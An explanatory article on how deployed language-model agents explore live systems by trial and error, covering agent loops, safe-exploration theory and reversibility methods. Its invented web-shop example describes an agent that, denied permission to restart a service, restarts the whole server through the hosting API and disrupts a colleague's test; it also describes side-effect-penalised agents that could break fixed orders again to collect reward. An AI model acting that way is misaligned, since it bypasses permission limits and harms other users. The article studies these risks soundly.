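# Trial-and-error exploration by deployed language-model agents in live environments

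## What trial and error by a deployed agent is

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools. It runs commands, queries databases and sends requests to other programs, and it reads each result before choosing the next action. Companies deploy such agents inside systems that staff and customers rely on. An agent starts with plenty of general knowledge, such as how a database works or what a web server does, but very little about the particular system, so it finds out how that system works by trial and error. It inspects the system, sends a request to see what comes back, changes a setting, and tries again after an error. Its weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusted, stay fixed throughout.

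Trial and error is harmless in a laboratory but risky in a working system, where each attempt is also a real action. An agent that submits an order form to learn how the form works may place an order.

### The agent loop

The model itself only takes in text and produces more text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does everything else, including running the model's commands, returning the results and enforcing limits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains this cycle step by step for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own machine.

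The loop starts when a user types a request. The harness adds the request to a longer text, called the context, which already holds standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and a note on the machine's current folder. The harness sends the context to the model, which either writes a final message to the user, ending the loop, or proposes a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs any proposed call, appends the call and its output to the end of the context, and sends the whole context back to the model. One request can set off hundreds of these rounds.

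The model's only memory of the session is the text of the conversation, which Codex sends in full with every call. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Whatever the agent has found out since it started is kept in that text, whereas in training the results of exploration change the weights. If the harness deleted a command's output from the context, the agent would have to run the command again to see it. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute when the conversation passes a set length. Details left out of the substitute are lost unless the agent wrote them to a file it can reread.

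Mistakes stay in the text as well. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, describe agents that treat a guess as a fact, keep a plan after the results have contradicted it, or assume a partly finished task is complete. Later steps build on the mistake, even though each looks sensible by itself. They call this task-state contamination.

### ReAct and Reflexion

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop a form that agents still use. The agent chooses each action from its context, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which records the observations o and actions a up to step t. ReAct added "thoughts", pieces of written reasoning that the model puts into the context between actions. A thought doesn't change the environment, but the model can use it in later steps. The model, Google's PaLM-540B, was frozen and learned the format from a handful of worked examples. In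 ALFWorld, a text game in which the player finds and moves household objects, the best ReAct prompt solved 71 per cent of 134 games. The best prompt without thoughts solved 45 per cent, and a system trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task solved 37 per cent.

Researchers disagree about why this worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the results to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test tasks, and finds that mixing thoughts with actions did not account for them. The agent needs the loop regardless of what the thoughts contribute, because it can only react to a result it has read.

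ReAct describes a single attempt, and *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) extended this to repeated attempts. In ALFWorld, the Reflexion harness ended an attempt once the agent had repeated an action and received the same response more than three times, or had taken more than 30 actions. The model then wrote a short account of what had gone wrong. The harness kept the last three accounts in the context, reset the game and let the agent start over. Over 12 trials the agent solved 130 of the 134 games, while agents that retried without these accounts stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials.

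Later results are less favorable to Reflexion. *META-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared it with an agent that kept no notes, using Gemini 3 Flash for both. On three text adventures, Reflexion averaged 48.9 points and the agent without notes 55.6; on three others, Reflexion averaged 5.8 and the agent without notes 5.1. Lou and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and six games is a small sample, but the results suggest that a written lesson can fail to help the agent that reads it, or even make it perform worse. In both studies, the game returned to its starting position after every attempt, whereas a company's servers are not reset between attempts. Lou and colleagues rely on the reset to attribute any improvement to the agent.

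### A web shop whose orders fail

In an invented example, a company runs a web shop and keeps a staging system, a second copy of the shop where employees test new versions before customers see them. Orders on staging have begun to fail, and a developer asks an agent to find out why. The agent has a shell (a program that accepts typed commands) on the staging server, a database client, and access to the hosting API, which lets programs restart, change or delete the machines the company rents. Its first steps might look like this.

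| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `tail -n 200 /var/log/shop/orders.log` | Many lines reading "payment request timed out after 2 s" |
| 2 | `SELECT status, count(*) FROM orders GROUP BY status;` | 212 failed, 3 paid |
| 3 | `curl -X POST localhost:8080/api/orders -d @test-order.json` | Error 500, same timeout message |
| 4 | The same test order, one minute later | The same error |
| 5 | `sed -i 's/PAYMENT_TIMEOUT=2/PAYMENT_TIMEOUT=30/' /etc/shop/orders.env` | No output |
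| 6 | `systemctl restart shop-orders` | "Access denied" |
| 7 | `POST /v1/servers/staging-2/restart`, through the hosting API | Accepted |

Reading the log and counting the orders are forms of inspection, in which the agent looks at the state of the system without intending to change it. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, counted inspection commands in 15,389 runs by the model DeepSeek-V3.2 inside Docker containers, which are isolated environments on a machine. Two commands, `ls` (list the files) and `cat` (print a file), made up 65 per cent of them. But a command's name doesn't reliably indicate what it does. Slightly more than half of the 88,208 uses of `cat` wrote to a file.

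The agent uses the test order to probe an interface, which means it sends the order program a request and learns from the response. Unlike a look at the log, the test order leaves a trace, because the database now holds another failed order and the shop may have set aside an item of stock for it.

Sending the same order again a minute later is a retry after an error, and here a reasonable one, since it helps to tell a passing fault from a lasting one. Agents also retry for no good reason. Yao and colleagues noticed that their agent would sometimes repeat its previous thoughts and actions and fail to get out of the circle. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) puts a number on the habit for one model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks: after 40.5 per cent of the results that contained an error, the base model issued the identical command again. (A sensible second try and a pointless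 one look the same in that count.)

Next the agent tries a longer timeout, because three orders did go through and the payment provider may just be slow. The order program reads its settings only when it starts, so the agent has to restart it. This is the only step in the table intended purely to carry out a plan, and the agent doesn't expect to learn anything from it. However, the attempt reveals that the agent's account isn't allowed to restart the program.

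So the agent works around the obstacle by asking the hosting API to restart the entire machine. This is also exploration, because the agent is finding out whether another way is open. It is also the step most likely to annoy somebody, because a colleague's half-finished test was running on the same machine. When the server comes back, a new test order fails after thirty seconds instead of two. This rules out a slowdown of only a few seconds, but the cause is still unknown.

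Whether an action counts as exploration depends on its purpose. If the developer had written "set the timeout to 30 seconds and restart the server", the same commands would only have carried out an instruction. Researchers who need to count exploratory actions often classify them by name instead. *Clearing the Fog* (2026), which studies agents in a simulated web shop, counts the next, back and home buttons as exploration, and searching, opening, selecting and buying as part of the task itself. This makes the actions easy to count, but it leaves out exploration done by searching, since a shopper who types a search is usually trying to find out what the shop sells.

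### Why an agent has to explore

An agent explores when it acts to find something out, and exploits when it acts on what it already knows. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to agents with tools, counting listing the flights on a given date as exploring and changing a reservation as exploiting. In practice one action often does both. The longer timeout tested a guess, and would also have been the repair if the guess had been right.

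Exploration takes up a good part of an agent's work. Sun and colleagues had a model label every step in successful runs as critical (needed for the solution), exploratory (useful for reducing uncertainty) or noisy (little expected progress, or the wrong direction). In command-line tasks, 43.2 per cent of the steps were exploratory and 25.1 per cent noisy, so just under a third were critical. The labelling model could see how each run had ended, and sorting the steps beforehand is much harder. Across search, command-line and programming tasks, the best general-purpose model scored 59.9 per cent on a measure that averages accuracy over the three labels, and a model that Sun and colleagues trained for the task scored 70.5 per cent. An agent about to try something, or a program monitoring it, often can't tell whether the attempt will be worthwhile.

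Good documentation removes some of the need for trial and error, but not all of it. The people who write it leave things out, and they describe in advance how a system is supposed to work. No manual for the web shop could contain the number of orders that failed this morning, or the setting that someone changed last night and forgot to mention. Sun and colleagues similarly argue that using a model to predict a command's output is difficult, because the output depends on the current files and running programs, and of little use when the agent can simply run the command.

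Looking for information can take several steps, each depending on the one before. In one case that Song and colleagues studied, the agent has to look up a patient before it can ask for the patient's records, because the second request needs an identifier from the first response. They looked for the first error in each of 142 failed runs. Depending on the model, 27 to 30 per cent of the failures came from exploration, meaning that the agent never found information the task required or was mistaken about where it was in the system. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Whoever runs the system can also make the agent's work easier. When Song and colleagues changed the environments to return more information at each step, handle routine calculations and bundle related calls, success rates rose by 6.7 to 12.5 per cent on average with no change to the model.

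Most agents seem to inspect their environment first, at least in the runs that Yang and colleagues counted, where 95.8 per cent began with an inspecting command, alone or together with a change. How much an agent inspects varies a lot with the model. On tasks that both Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved, Claude took 3.8 turns on average and DeepSeek took 7.3.

### What makes an environment live

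An environment is live when people use it, actions in it have real effects, and no one can fully reset it. The early agents never worked in one. Yao and colleagues note that their agents could not actually buy anything in the test shop or edit Wikipedia, and they warn of the dangers of letting a model do more.

The staging system in the example is live in most of the ways that matter, although people treat staging as the opposite of live. The company could rebuild the server from a saved copy, but the testers would lose a week's work, and a customer whose address was in the test data would still have received a confirmation of an order she never placed. The payment provider, an outside firm, keeps its own record of every request. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates local state, the files and running programs on the agent's machine, from remote state, which belongs to whoever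 provides the service and which the agent can read or change only through that service's interface. Restoring local state does not change remote state. If an agent corrects records in a remote database and writes a report on the corrections to a local file, restoring the local files removes the report but leaves the corrections in place.

A sandbox, which confines the agent's commands to a closed-off area, has the same gap. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers the built-in shell, while tools that a user connects from other providers are responsible for enforcing their own protections. A shell sandbox around the web shop's agent would not restrict its calls to the hosting API. The credentials for that API are real, and a single access token may open the company's whole account, including the public shop. The hosting company's computers will carry out a deletion even if the agent meant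 it as an experiment.

The agent's trials can affect other users, and those users' actions also make it harder for the agent to tell what its own actions did. If orders had started working after step 7, the agent would probably have credited the longer timeout, even though a colleague could have repaired the payment connection in the same minute. In a game that doesn't change between moves, the agent can much more easily trace a change in what it sees to something it did.

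Some effects also appear late. Each failing order now holds its connection for thirty seconds, fifteen times as long as before. Nobody notices during a quiet afternoon, but in the evening the testers send a few thousand orders at once, the connections run out, and the staging shop stops responding. Guo and colleagues mention this danger for systems that customers use, where an agent running commands that no person has reviewed may break something before anyone sees the mistake. By then the agent may have ended its session hours ago, and no model is still reading the context that contains the line about the timeout.

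## How exploring in context differs from exploring during training

Most of what researchers know about exploration comes from reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a program's weights to make actions that earn a high numerical reward more likely. The agent in the web shop also tries actions whose outcomes it doesn't know. But its weights stay fixed while it works, and the shop doesn't reset after a mistake, so much of the older theory applies poorly to it.

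| | Exploring during training | Exploring in context |
|---|---|---|
| Where findings go | Into the weights | Into the context, or into notes the agent can reread |
| Number of trials | Often thousands | A few, sometimes one |
| After a trial | The environment returns to its starting state | The environment stays as the agent left it |
| Source of variation | Random actions, and bonuses for unfamiliar ones | Sampling from the model's probabilities, and reasoning |
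| Who pays for a mistake | Mostly the developer, in computing time | The system's owner and the people who use it |
| What survives the session | New weights, which every later user gets | Saved notes, and whatever the agent changed |

Whenever exploration happens, it counts as training exploration if its findings update the model's weights, and as in-context exploration if they only enter the model's context. If a company kept training a model on its attempts in a live system, those attempts would count as training exploration, however real their effects were.

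Training usually needs many examples to shift a model's weights, but an agent can use a finding as soon as it is in context. It has to read "Access denied" only once to know that its account can't restart an order program. When the session ends, the agent loses any finding it hasn't written down, but its changes to the environment remain. A thirty-second timeout that it added to a settings file stays there, possibly with nobody knowing why it was set.

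Agents also get far fewer trials in context than during training. For one comparison, Lou and colleagues trained a small model with reinforcement learning on 1,920 trial runs. At test time, their agents got six attempts at a text adventure and three at a task on a website. In deployment, a developer who asks an agent to fix failing orders expects the first attempt to work.

Training algorithms make a program vary its behavior. The ε-greedy method usually picks the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε it picks a random one. Other methods reward novelty. R-MAX, as described in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012), adds a bonus ξ to the reward r for any action whose results are still uncertain. The program maximizes the expected sum of r + ξ, so it keeps trying unfamiliar actions until none remain.

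A language-model agent normally has neither device. The software that runs the model samples each word from the model's probabilities, so two attempts can differ, and the model also reasons about what is worth trying. The web shop's agent tried a longer timeout because three orders had gone through, which random actions would almost never have led it to do. But random typing in a shell mostly produces error messages, whereas a fluent agent types commands that work.

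Random actions are acceptable in training because when an agent wrecks a practice environment, the developer usually loses only a little computing time. In the web shop, however, the agent's restart disrupted a colleague's half-finished test that was running on the machine.

### A fixed policy whose behavior changes

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. In the simplest trained systems it depends only on the current state:

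π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the action and θ stands for the weights. In the same state, such a system always has the same probabilities, so it can improve only if training changes θ. An in-context explorer also takes its history into account:

π_θ(aₜ | sₜ, hₜ), where hₜ = (s₁, a₁, …, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The weights stay fixed, but the history grows with every step, and the agent's action probabilities change with it. The shop's server is in practically the same condition just before and just after the refused restart, but trying the command again is pointless because the history now includes the refusal.

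Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, define policies for agents in general as functions of everything that has happened so far. They point out that a single fixed function can behave one way on histories shorter than 100 steps and another way on longer ones, so an agent can learn without any change to its weights. The history matters even more on a real server, because the agent sees only the output of its commands and has to infer the rest of the server's state from earlier results.

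Lou and colleagues use similar notation to write the policy update between attempts as πₖ₊₁ = f(πₖ, Hₖ), where πₖ is the agent's policy in attempt k, Hₖ is the record of all attempts so far, and f is the procedure for learning from experience. f can change the weights or the prompt. Reflexion uses a hand-designed f that changes only the prompt, by adding written accounts of failure.

### What training leaves in the explorer

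The context holds the agent's findings and instructions, but training has already shaped how the agent reacts to them, including how readily it gives up. Suppose a solved task earns a reward of 1, an unsolved one earns 0, and one more attempt would succeed with probability p. If attempts carry no penalty, another attempt always has a higher expected reward than stopping, even at p = 0.02. If each attempt reduces the reward by c, the agent should go on only when p is greater than c, so at p = 0.02 and c = 0.05 it should stop.

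When reinforcement learning uses resettable environments and rewards only solving the task, failed attempts have almost no consequences. This should produce an agent that keeps trying even when its chance of success is slim. When that agent is deployed at the web shop and gets "Access denied" while trying to restart the machine, it looks for another way to restart it.

This is an inference from how rewards work. The effect is harder to measure because models also differ in many other ways. The gap in turns that Yang and colleagues measured between DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 is consistent with persistence being a property of the model, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the gap.

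An operator can restrain exploration with a written instruction such as "ask before restarting a machine", though how reliably the agent obeys depends on its training. When agents ignored their guidance and repeating the explanation didn't help, Lou and colleagues shortened the plan and put the critical command right beside the observation that should trigger it. They also mention researchers who use reinforcement learning to directly train exploration across several attempts, which makes the agent's way of exploring itself a product of training.

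### Retrying, reflecting and updating the weights

After a failed attempt, an agent can simply try again, or it can write down a lesson and read it before the next attempt. A training program can also use the lesson to change the model's weights. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks with short answers that a program can check.

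Qwen3.6-27B solved 64 tasks at the first attempt. With plain retrying it solved 82, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. It solved 75 with a written reflection in its context and 92 with weight updates.

For the weight updates, the model first wrote up to 24 short examples of what it should have done. A training program then used these to fit an adapter, a small set of extra weights at most about 0.02 per cent the size of the model. Writing the examples and fitting the adapter took about eight minutes on one graphics processor. The agent then tried again with the adapter, and if it failed again, it removed the adapter and made one last attempt. Seven of the 92 successes came from that last attempt, and the remaining 85 are only three more than plain retrying achieved.

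The case for weight updates is stronger when the same task recurs. Kansal and colleagues took 185 tasks that the agent had failed, from three benchmarks, and presented each one three times, with up to two attempts each time. The agent solved 18.9 per cent of the tasks on all three occasions with stored adapters, compared with 9.7 per cent by retrying. Even with adapters, it failed about four in five tasks on at least one occasion.

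Text also has to fit in the model's context. The full records of the 101 failures on GAIA would have filled that context more than ten times over, and even the lessons alone were too long. But people can read a written lesson and give it to a different model, whereas an adapter works only with the model it came from.

None of this transfers easily to the web shop. The method starts from a detected failure, and in these experiments the benchmark's checker judged whether an attempt had failed. To protect the model's existing abilities, the method also gives every task to the unchanged model first and loads a stored lesson only if that attempt fails. A failed first attempt does no damage when the task is a research question, but if the agent's first attempt at repairing the shop deletes a table of orders, the method loads the lesson about deleting tables only after the deletion.

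Lou and colleagues got the opposite result on text adventures, where written guidance raised scores more than weight updates did. They scored each series of attempts as a share of the maximum, giving later attempts more weight. On three games used to develop the method, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 0.084 with no learning, 0.122 with the best of three weight-update methods, and 0.182 with written guidance. On three other games, the scores were 0.094, 0.157 and 0.201, respectively.

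A likely reason for the disagreement is the amount of training data. Six attempts at a game that seldom awards points give a training algorithm very little to learn from, whereas Kansal and colleagues turned each failure into about two dozen training examples. Both teams also compared their own methods with alternatives they had set up themselves.

### Rules for exploring that a program found

The written guidance came from Meta-TTL, which tries to learn good rules for learning. One model plays, and between attempts a second model reads the record and rewrites the player's instructions. Meta-TTL improves the second model's own instructions. A third model reads a complete series of attempts and proposes a revision to those instructions, which the program keeps only if it helps on a set of validation tasks. Developing these instructions took 12 to 15 rounds and roughly $30 to $70 in model fees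 for each benchmark. With Gemini 3 Flash as the player, the average score was 103.7 on the three development games and 10.6 on the three other games, both roughly double the scores of the agent without notes.

The rules for text adventures are cautious. The agent should treat untested exits and interactions as "potentially lethal, trapping, timed, one-way, or costly", and should never assume that going in the opposite direction leads back. A test should have a clear question, a limited number of commands, a visible sign of success or failure, and a plan for what to do afterwards. The agent should keep what it has observed separate from what it suspects, and advice that the player ignored counts as untested.

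In the game *Balances*, taking coins off a pair of scales traps the player in a cave. The player's next two ideas were both wrong, but the player lost no points because each new list of commands began with the ones that had already earned 15. On the fifth attempt, the player swapped one coin for another and the scales balanced. By the sixth, the score had reached 25.

The caution applies to points and turns, though, and the game always restarted. Another method in the same study produced a prompt warning that walking north into a certain restaurant means instant death, which an agent had learned by walking in.

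A rule that each attempt starts from the initial state holds for these games but not for the web shop, where the longer timeout and the extra failed orders would still be there in a second session. The rules that Meta-TTL found for websites are closer to what an agent needs in a live system. Under those rules, an agent should expect a new session to lose typed text and open menus but usually keep changes that the site has confirmed, and it should not blindly repeat purchases or deletions.

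### Keeping a way back

Reinforcement learning researchers usually model an environment as a Markov decision process, a set of states in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. The process is ergodic if some policy leads from any state to any other. Informally, as Moldovan and Abbeel put it, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Most exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, but the assumption is false for most physical machines. For example, a model helicopter that has crashed can't fly back to where it started.

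Moldovan and Abbeel define safe exploration as keeping a way back. Let s₀ be the home state, πₒ the policy for exploring, and S_T the state the agent has reached at the moment T when someone recalls it. The exploring policy is safe at level δ if there is a return policy πᵣ for which

E[Pr(πᵣ leads from S_T to s₀)] ≥ δ.

The average covers the places exploring might have taken the agent and every version of the environment it still considers possible. At δ = 0.9, the agent must have at least a 90 per cent chance of getting home whenever someone calls it back.

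A list of safe actions is not enough to define safe exploration, because the same action can belong to a safe plan or an unsafe one. For example, a command to delete orders inside a database transaction does no lasting harm if the agent then rolls the transaction back, but does permanent harm if the agent commits it. The number of repetitions also matters, since one test order is a nuisance but ten thousand can stop the shop from operating.

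The agent also has to know which action would restore the earlier state, not just that one exists. Suppose it knows that one of two backups is intact, but not which one, and that restoring the damaged backup overwrites the intact one. Recovery is possible, but the agent has only an even chance of picking the right backup.

Averages can also mislead an agent. A restore command might always work or never work, depending on the server's configuration. An agent that averages the two possibilities treats each try as an independent chance of success and concludes that enough retries will succeed, when in fact a single failure means the command will fail every time.

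Determining whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, though it sometimes rules out safe moves. They tested it on a simulated Mars rover exploring a patch of real terrain measuring two kilometers by one. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees, so it could get stuck in a crater.

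| Required chance of getting back | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain |
|---|---|
| 98 per cent | 7,680 |
| 90 per cent | 12,660 |
| 70 per cent | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. A requirement of 100 per cent left the rover no way to explore. The figures cover only one patch of simulated ground, so the 70 per cent row is not a recommendation, but they show that a safety limit can increase how much an agent learns.

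*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a later method that starts from a set of states known to be safe and expands it cautiously, again taking into account whether the agent can get back.

For the web shop, someone has to decide what counts as home, the state the agent should be able to return to. The agent can't restore the exact earlier state after its first command, because the logs have grown. A workable definition is "orders, settings and test data as they were this morning". By that standard, the agent can reverse its change to the timeout, but it can't take back the email it sent to a customer about an order she never placed.

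### An agent that must try everything

Moldovan and Abbeel's explorer may leave parts of its world unexplored. Cohen and colleagues ask what happens to an agent that may not. They consider agents that are asymptotically optimal, meaning that in the long run they do as well as anyone could from the position they are in. In symbols, the strong version requires that

V*_ν(h₍<ₜ₎) − V^π_ν(h₍<ₜ₎) → 0

with probability 1 in every environment ν that a computer could simulate. V^π is the future reward that the agent's policy can expect after the history h, with distant rewards counting for less, and V* is the best that any policy could expect. The standard is lower than it sounds. An agent stuck in a trap meets it, as long as nobody else could do better from inside the trap.

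Even so, Cohen and colleagues prove that for such an agent any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning the agent eventually stops getting recognizable chances to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their word, incapacitated.

The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying every course of action forever. Suppose it gave up on one after n tries. There is a conceivable environment that matches the real one exactly up to that point, but where try n + 1 brings maximum reward forever. The agent must do well in that environment too, and it can't distinguish the two from its history, so it can't give up. If some course of action has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent on each try, the chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. When ε is one in a thousand, that bound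 is about 37 per cent after 1,000 tries and less than 0.01 per cent after 10,000.

The theorem has strong assumptions. The environment never restarts, the agent has unlimited time, and it can't rule out any computable environment in advance. Rewards must also never settle close to the maximum for good, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption, since an agent with near-perfect rewards forever could stop exploring. (The existing algorithms of this type try everything even without that last assumption.)

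Like the environments in the theory, the web shop doesn't restart and certainly has traps, but the theory's other assumptions fit it poorly. The developer wants working orders this afternoon and hasn't asked for an agent that is optimal in every conceivable shop. The session ends after perhaps a few hundred steps, and the model has already learned a great deal about databases from its training data. In some conceivable shop, deleting the orders database makes every later payment succeed. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to test that possibility, but a sensible agent can leave it untested.

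An agent that weighs probabilities can decide that it has explored enough. Suppose one button always gives a reward of 0.5. A second button has a one-half probability of never giving a reward. Otherwise, it gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 per press from then on. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. At the start, pressing the second button once and returning to the first if it fails has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never pressing it, so the agent should try it. If the agent presses the second button at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the button never gives a reward rises to 102/103. The expected value of trying it again is then at most about 0.46, which is less than 0.5, so the agent should stay with the first button.

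A language model doesn't carry out this calculation, and its beliefs about an unfamiliar server may be wrong. Even so, the theorem doesn't imply that a deployed agent will wreck the shop. But the long-run risk also builds up across many short sessions. If a company starts 10,000 sessions, each with a one in 10,000 chance of ruining something, the chance of at least one ruin is 63 per cent.

### One ruinous command in ten

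Suppose the agent has never tried ten of a system's commands, one of which would permanently ruin the system. It tries one new command per run, in random order.

In training, the agent has 10,000 episodes, with a reset after each, and runs the ruinous command for the first time within ten episodes. If that one accident teaches it to avoid the command, it loses one episode in 10,000, or 0.01 per cent. If the training algorithm needs fifty such accidents to change the weights enough, the agent still loses only 0.5 per cent of its episodes.

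If the agent explores in a live system that would otherwise have served 10,000 runs, it still tries the ruinous command within the first ten, but this time it loses that run and every later one, about 9,995 on average. It learns the same thing about the command in both cases, but the live system has no runs left in which to use it.

Suppose an agent tries ten commands in random order and stops once one works, as a real agent would. If one command solves the problem and another is ruinous, the agent has a one in two chance of running the ruinous one first. If prior knowledge lets it recognize and skip the ruinous command 99 times out of 100, the risk falls to one in 200. But some ruinous commands are harder to recognize than `DROP DATABASE`. A hosting API call that replaces a server's disk, for example, may have a harmless name.

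### What carries over from safe reinforcement learning

Researchers have developed many methods for limiting harm while a program learns, but most don't apply directly to the web shop because they rely on conditions it doesn't meet.

Methods that learn over many episodes can tolerate early accidents and still report a low average accident rate, but the shop's agent may have only one session. Many methods also need a cost signal, a number that states how much harm each action did. Constrained decision processes, which cap the total cost, and attempts to apply the same idea to learning in context both depend on this signal. The hosting API answered the restart request with "Accepted" and gave no number for the colleague's lost test. Without resets, the agent also can't repeat an experiment from the same starting point to check what caused the result.

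The reasoning about traps doesn't need any of these conditions. Some changes can't be undone in a shop, just as on Mars, and whether a step is safe depends on what the agent does next. If the agent is unsure how the system works, its way back has to work under each explanation it takes seriously. It also still makes sense to start from what is known to be safe. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a beginner with a model helicopter, who lifts it just off the ground and sets it straight back down a few times before going higher. The web shop's agent was less careful and edited the settings file without making a copy, but it could still undo the change because the old timeout of two seconds was in its context.

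## Deciding which actions may be tried

The web shop's agent had a record of the old timeout only by chance. To avoid relying on chance, an operator has to decide before the run starts which actions the agent may try. The usual advice from reinforcement learning is to prefer reversible actions, meaning those that someone can undo with acceptable effort and expense. Researchers have found several ways for a program to recognize such actions, but most require something a language-model agent in a live system doesn't have.

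### A reset policy with a veto

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained two policies together. The forward policy learns the task, while the reset policy learns to bring the robot back to where it started. Before the robot carries out an action a that the forward policy proposes in state s, the program looks up how well the reset policy expects to do afterwards. It allows the action only if

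Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min.

If the reset policy earns 1 for getting back and 0 for failing, Q_reset is the estimated probability of getting back. When that value is too low, the robot skips the action and the reset policy takes over. At first the robot can return from very few places, so it stays close to home, and its range grows as the reset policy improves. Moldovan and Abbeel had also required a way back, but their method needed exact planning in small environments, while a learned estimate works in larger ones.

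In a small grid world, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78 per cent without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training to reach the same final reward.

Halving the number of manual resets still leaves many. Early in training, the reset policy misses some dangerous states, and after it fails to reset the environment a set number of times, someone has to do it manually. The web shop has no one available to do this.

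A language-model agent has no trained Q_reset either. It can still follow the rule by writing down the command that would reverse each change and skipping the change if it can't produce one. This relies on the model's own judgment of recoverability, which may be poor even when the model has the relevant information. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, gave the vision-language model Qwen2-VL camera images from simulated robot tasks and asked whether the robot could still recover. Its answers scored 0.52 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations scored above 0.95. Qwen2-VL is an old model and was tested on robot tasks, so a current model may do much better in a shell, but operators shouldn't assume so without testing.

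### A penalty for lost possibilities

A veto has no way to allow an irreversible action that the task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, illustrate this with a robot that could break a vase on its way across a room and another that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Neither can undo the damage, but only the vase is a mistake. They therefore subtract a penalty from the reward r and let the agent weigh the two:

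r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here d measures how far the current state has moved from a baseline state s′, and β sets the weight given to that distance. With a suitable β, an agent would break eggs to make an omelette but wouldn't break a vase to save a few seconds.

The simplest choice for d is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. That measure reaches its maximum with the first irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead add up everything that has become harder to reach:

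d_RR(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0), summed over all states s in S

S is the set of all states, and |S| is the number of states. R(x; y) is the reachability of y from x, which is 1 if the agent can certainly get from x to y and 0 if it can't. A discounted version also gives less credit for slow routes. Taking the maximum with 0 means that only losses of reachability count.

Suppose the web shop has three backups that the agent can delete but not recreate. Each backup either exists or is gone, so there are eight possible states, and the agent can reach all of them at the start. If it deletes one backup, it can still reach four states, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. If it deletes all three, it can reach only one state, so the penalty is 7/8 = 0.875. The simpler measure gives 1 in both cases. But relative reachability counts every state equally, so deleting an empty backup gets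 the same penalty as deleting the only one that works.

The choice of baseline matters too. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is also penalized for irreversible changes that other people make, so it has an incentive to prevent them. In one test, agents with this baseline took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. In the web shop, such an agent would have a reason to block a colleague's new release.

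Another possible baseline is the state the environment would be in if the agent had never acted. An agent with this baseline earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back to be smashed, because it would have broken without the agent. Similarly, the shop's agent could collect its reward for getting orders to work and then break them again.

Krakovna and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that one step, and simulate what follows in both cases so that delayed damage counts. Combined with relative reachability, this comparison avoided all of these behaviors in their grid worlds. The calculation needs a list of every state and a reliable prediction of what each action will lead to, and nobody has either for a working server. But an agent can still ask, before each change, what its colleagues can do now that they couldn't do afterwards.

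### Learning reversibility from experience

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent doesn't model its environment well enough to judge reversibility, according to Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) instead estimate reversibility from the order of events in recorded runs. They train a program to put pairs of events in chronological order. If one event always comes after the other, something irreversible probably happened in between. The program's estimate is near 1 when the order never varies and near 0.5 when the agent goes back and forth. In the shop's records, the timeout might change from 2 to 30 and back several times, but a shipped order never becomes an unpaid one.

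The order of events also reflects people's habits. If the company has never needed to restore a deleted file, deletion will look permanent even though the backups are good. That error makes an agent too cautious, but the method can also fail to detect a loss that really is permanent. Shaik and Venkataraman give the example of an object that has fallen to the floor beyond a robot's reach. Because nothing moves after the fall, the moments that follow look the same in either order, and the program can't distinguish a permanent loss from a harmless pause.

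A language-model agent starting a session has no record of earlier runs in this particular shop, though the company may have years of logs that it could use instead. The model was also trained on a lot of text about which commands people can undo, which is probably more useful than any statistic it could gather in an afternoon.

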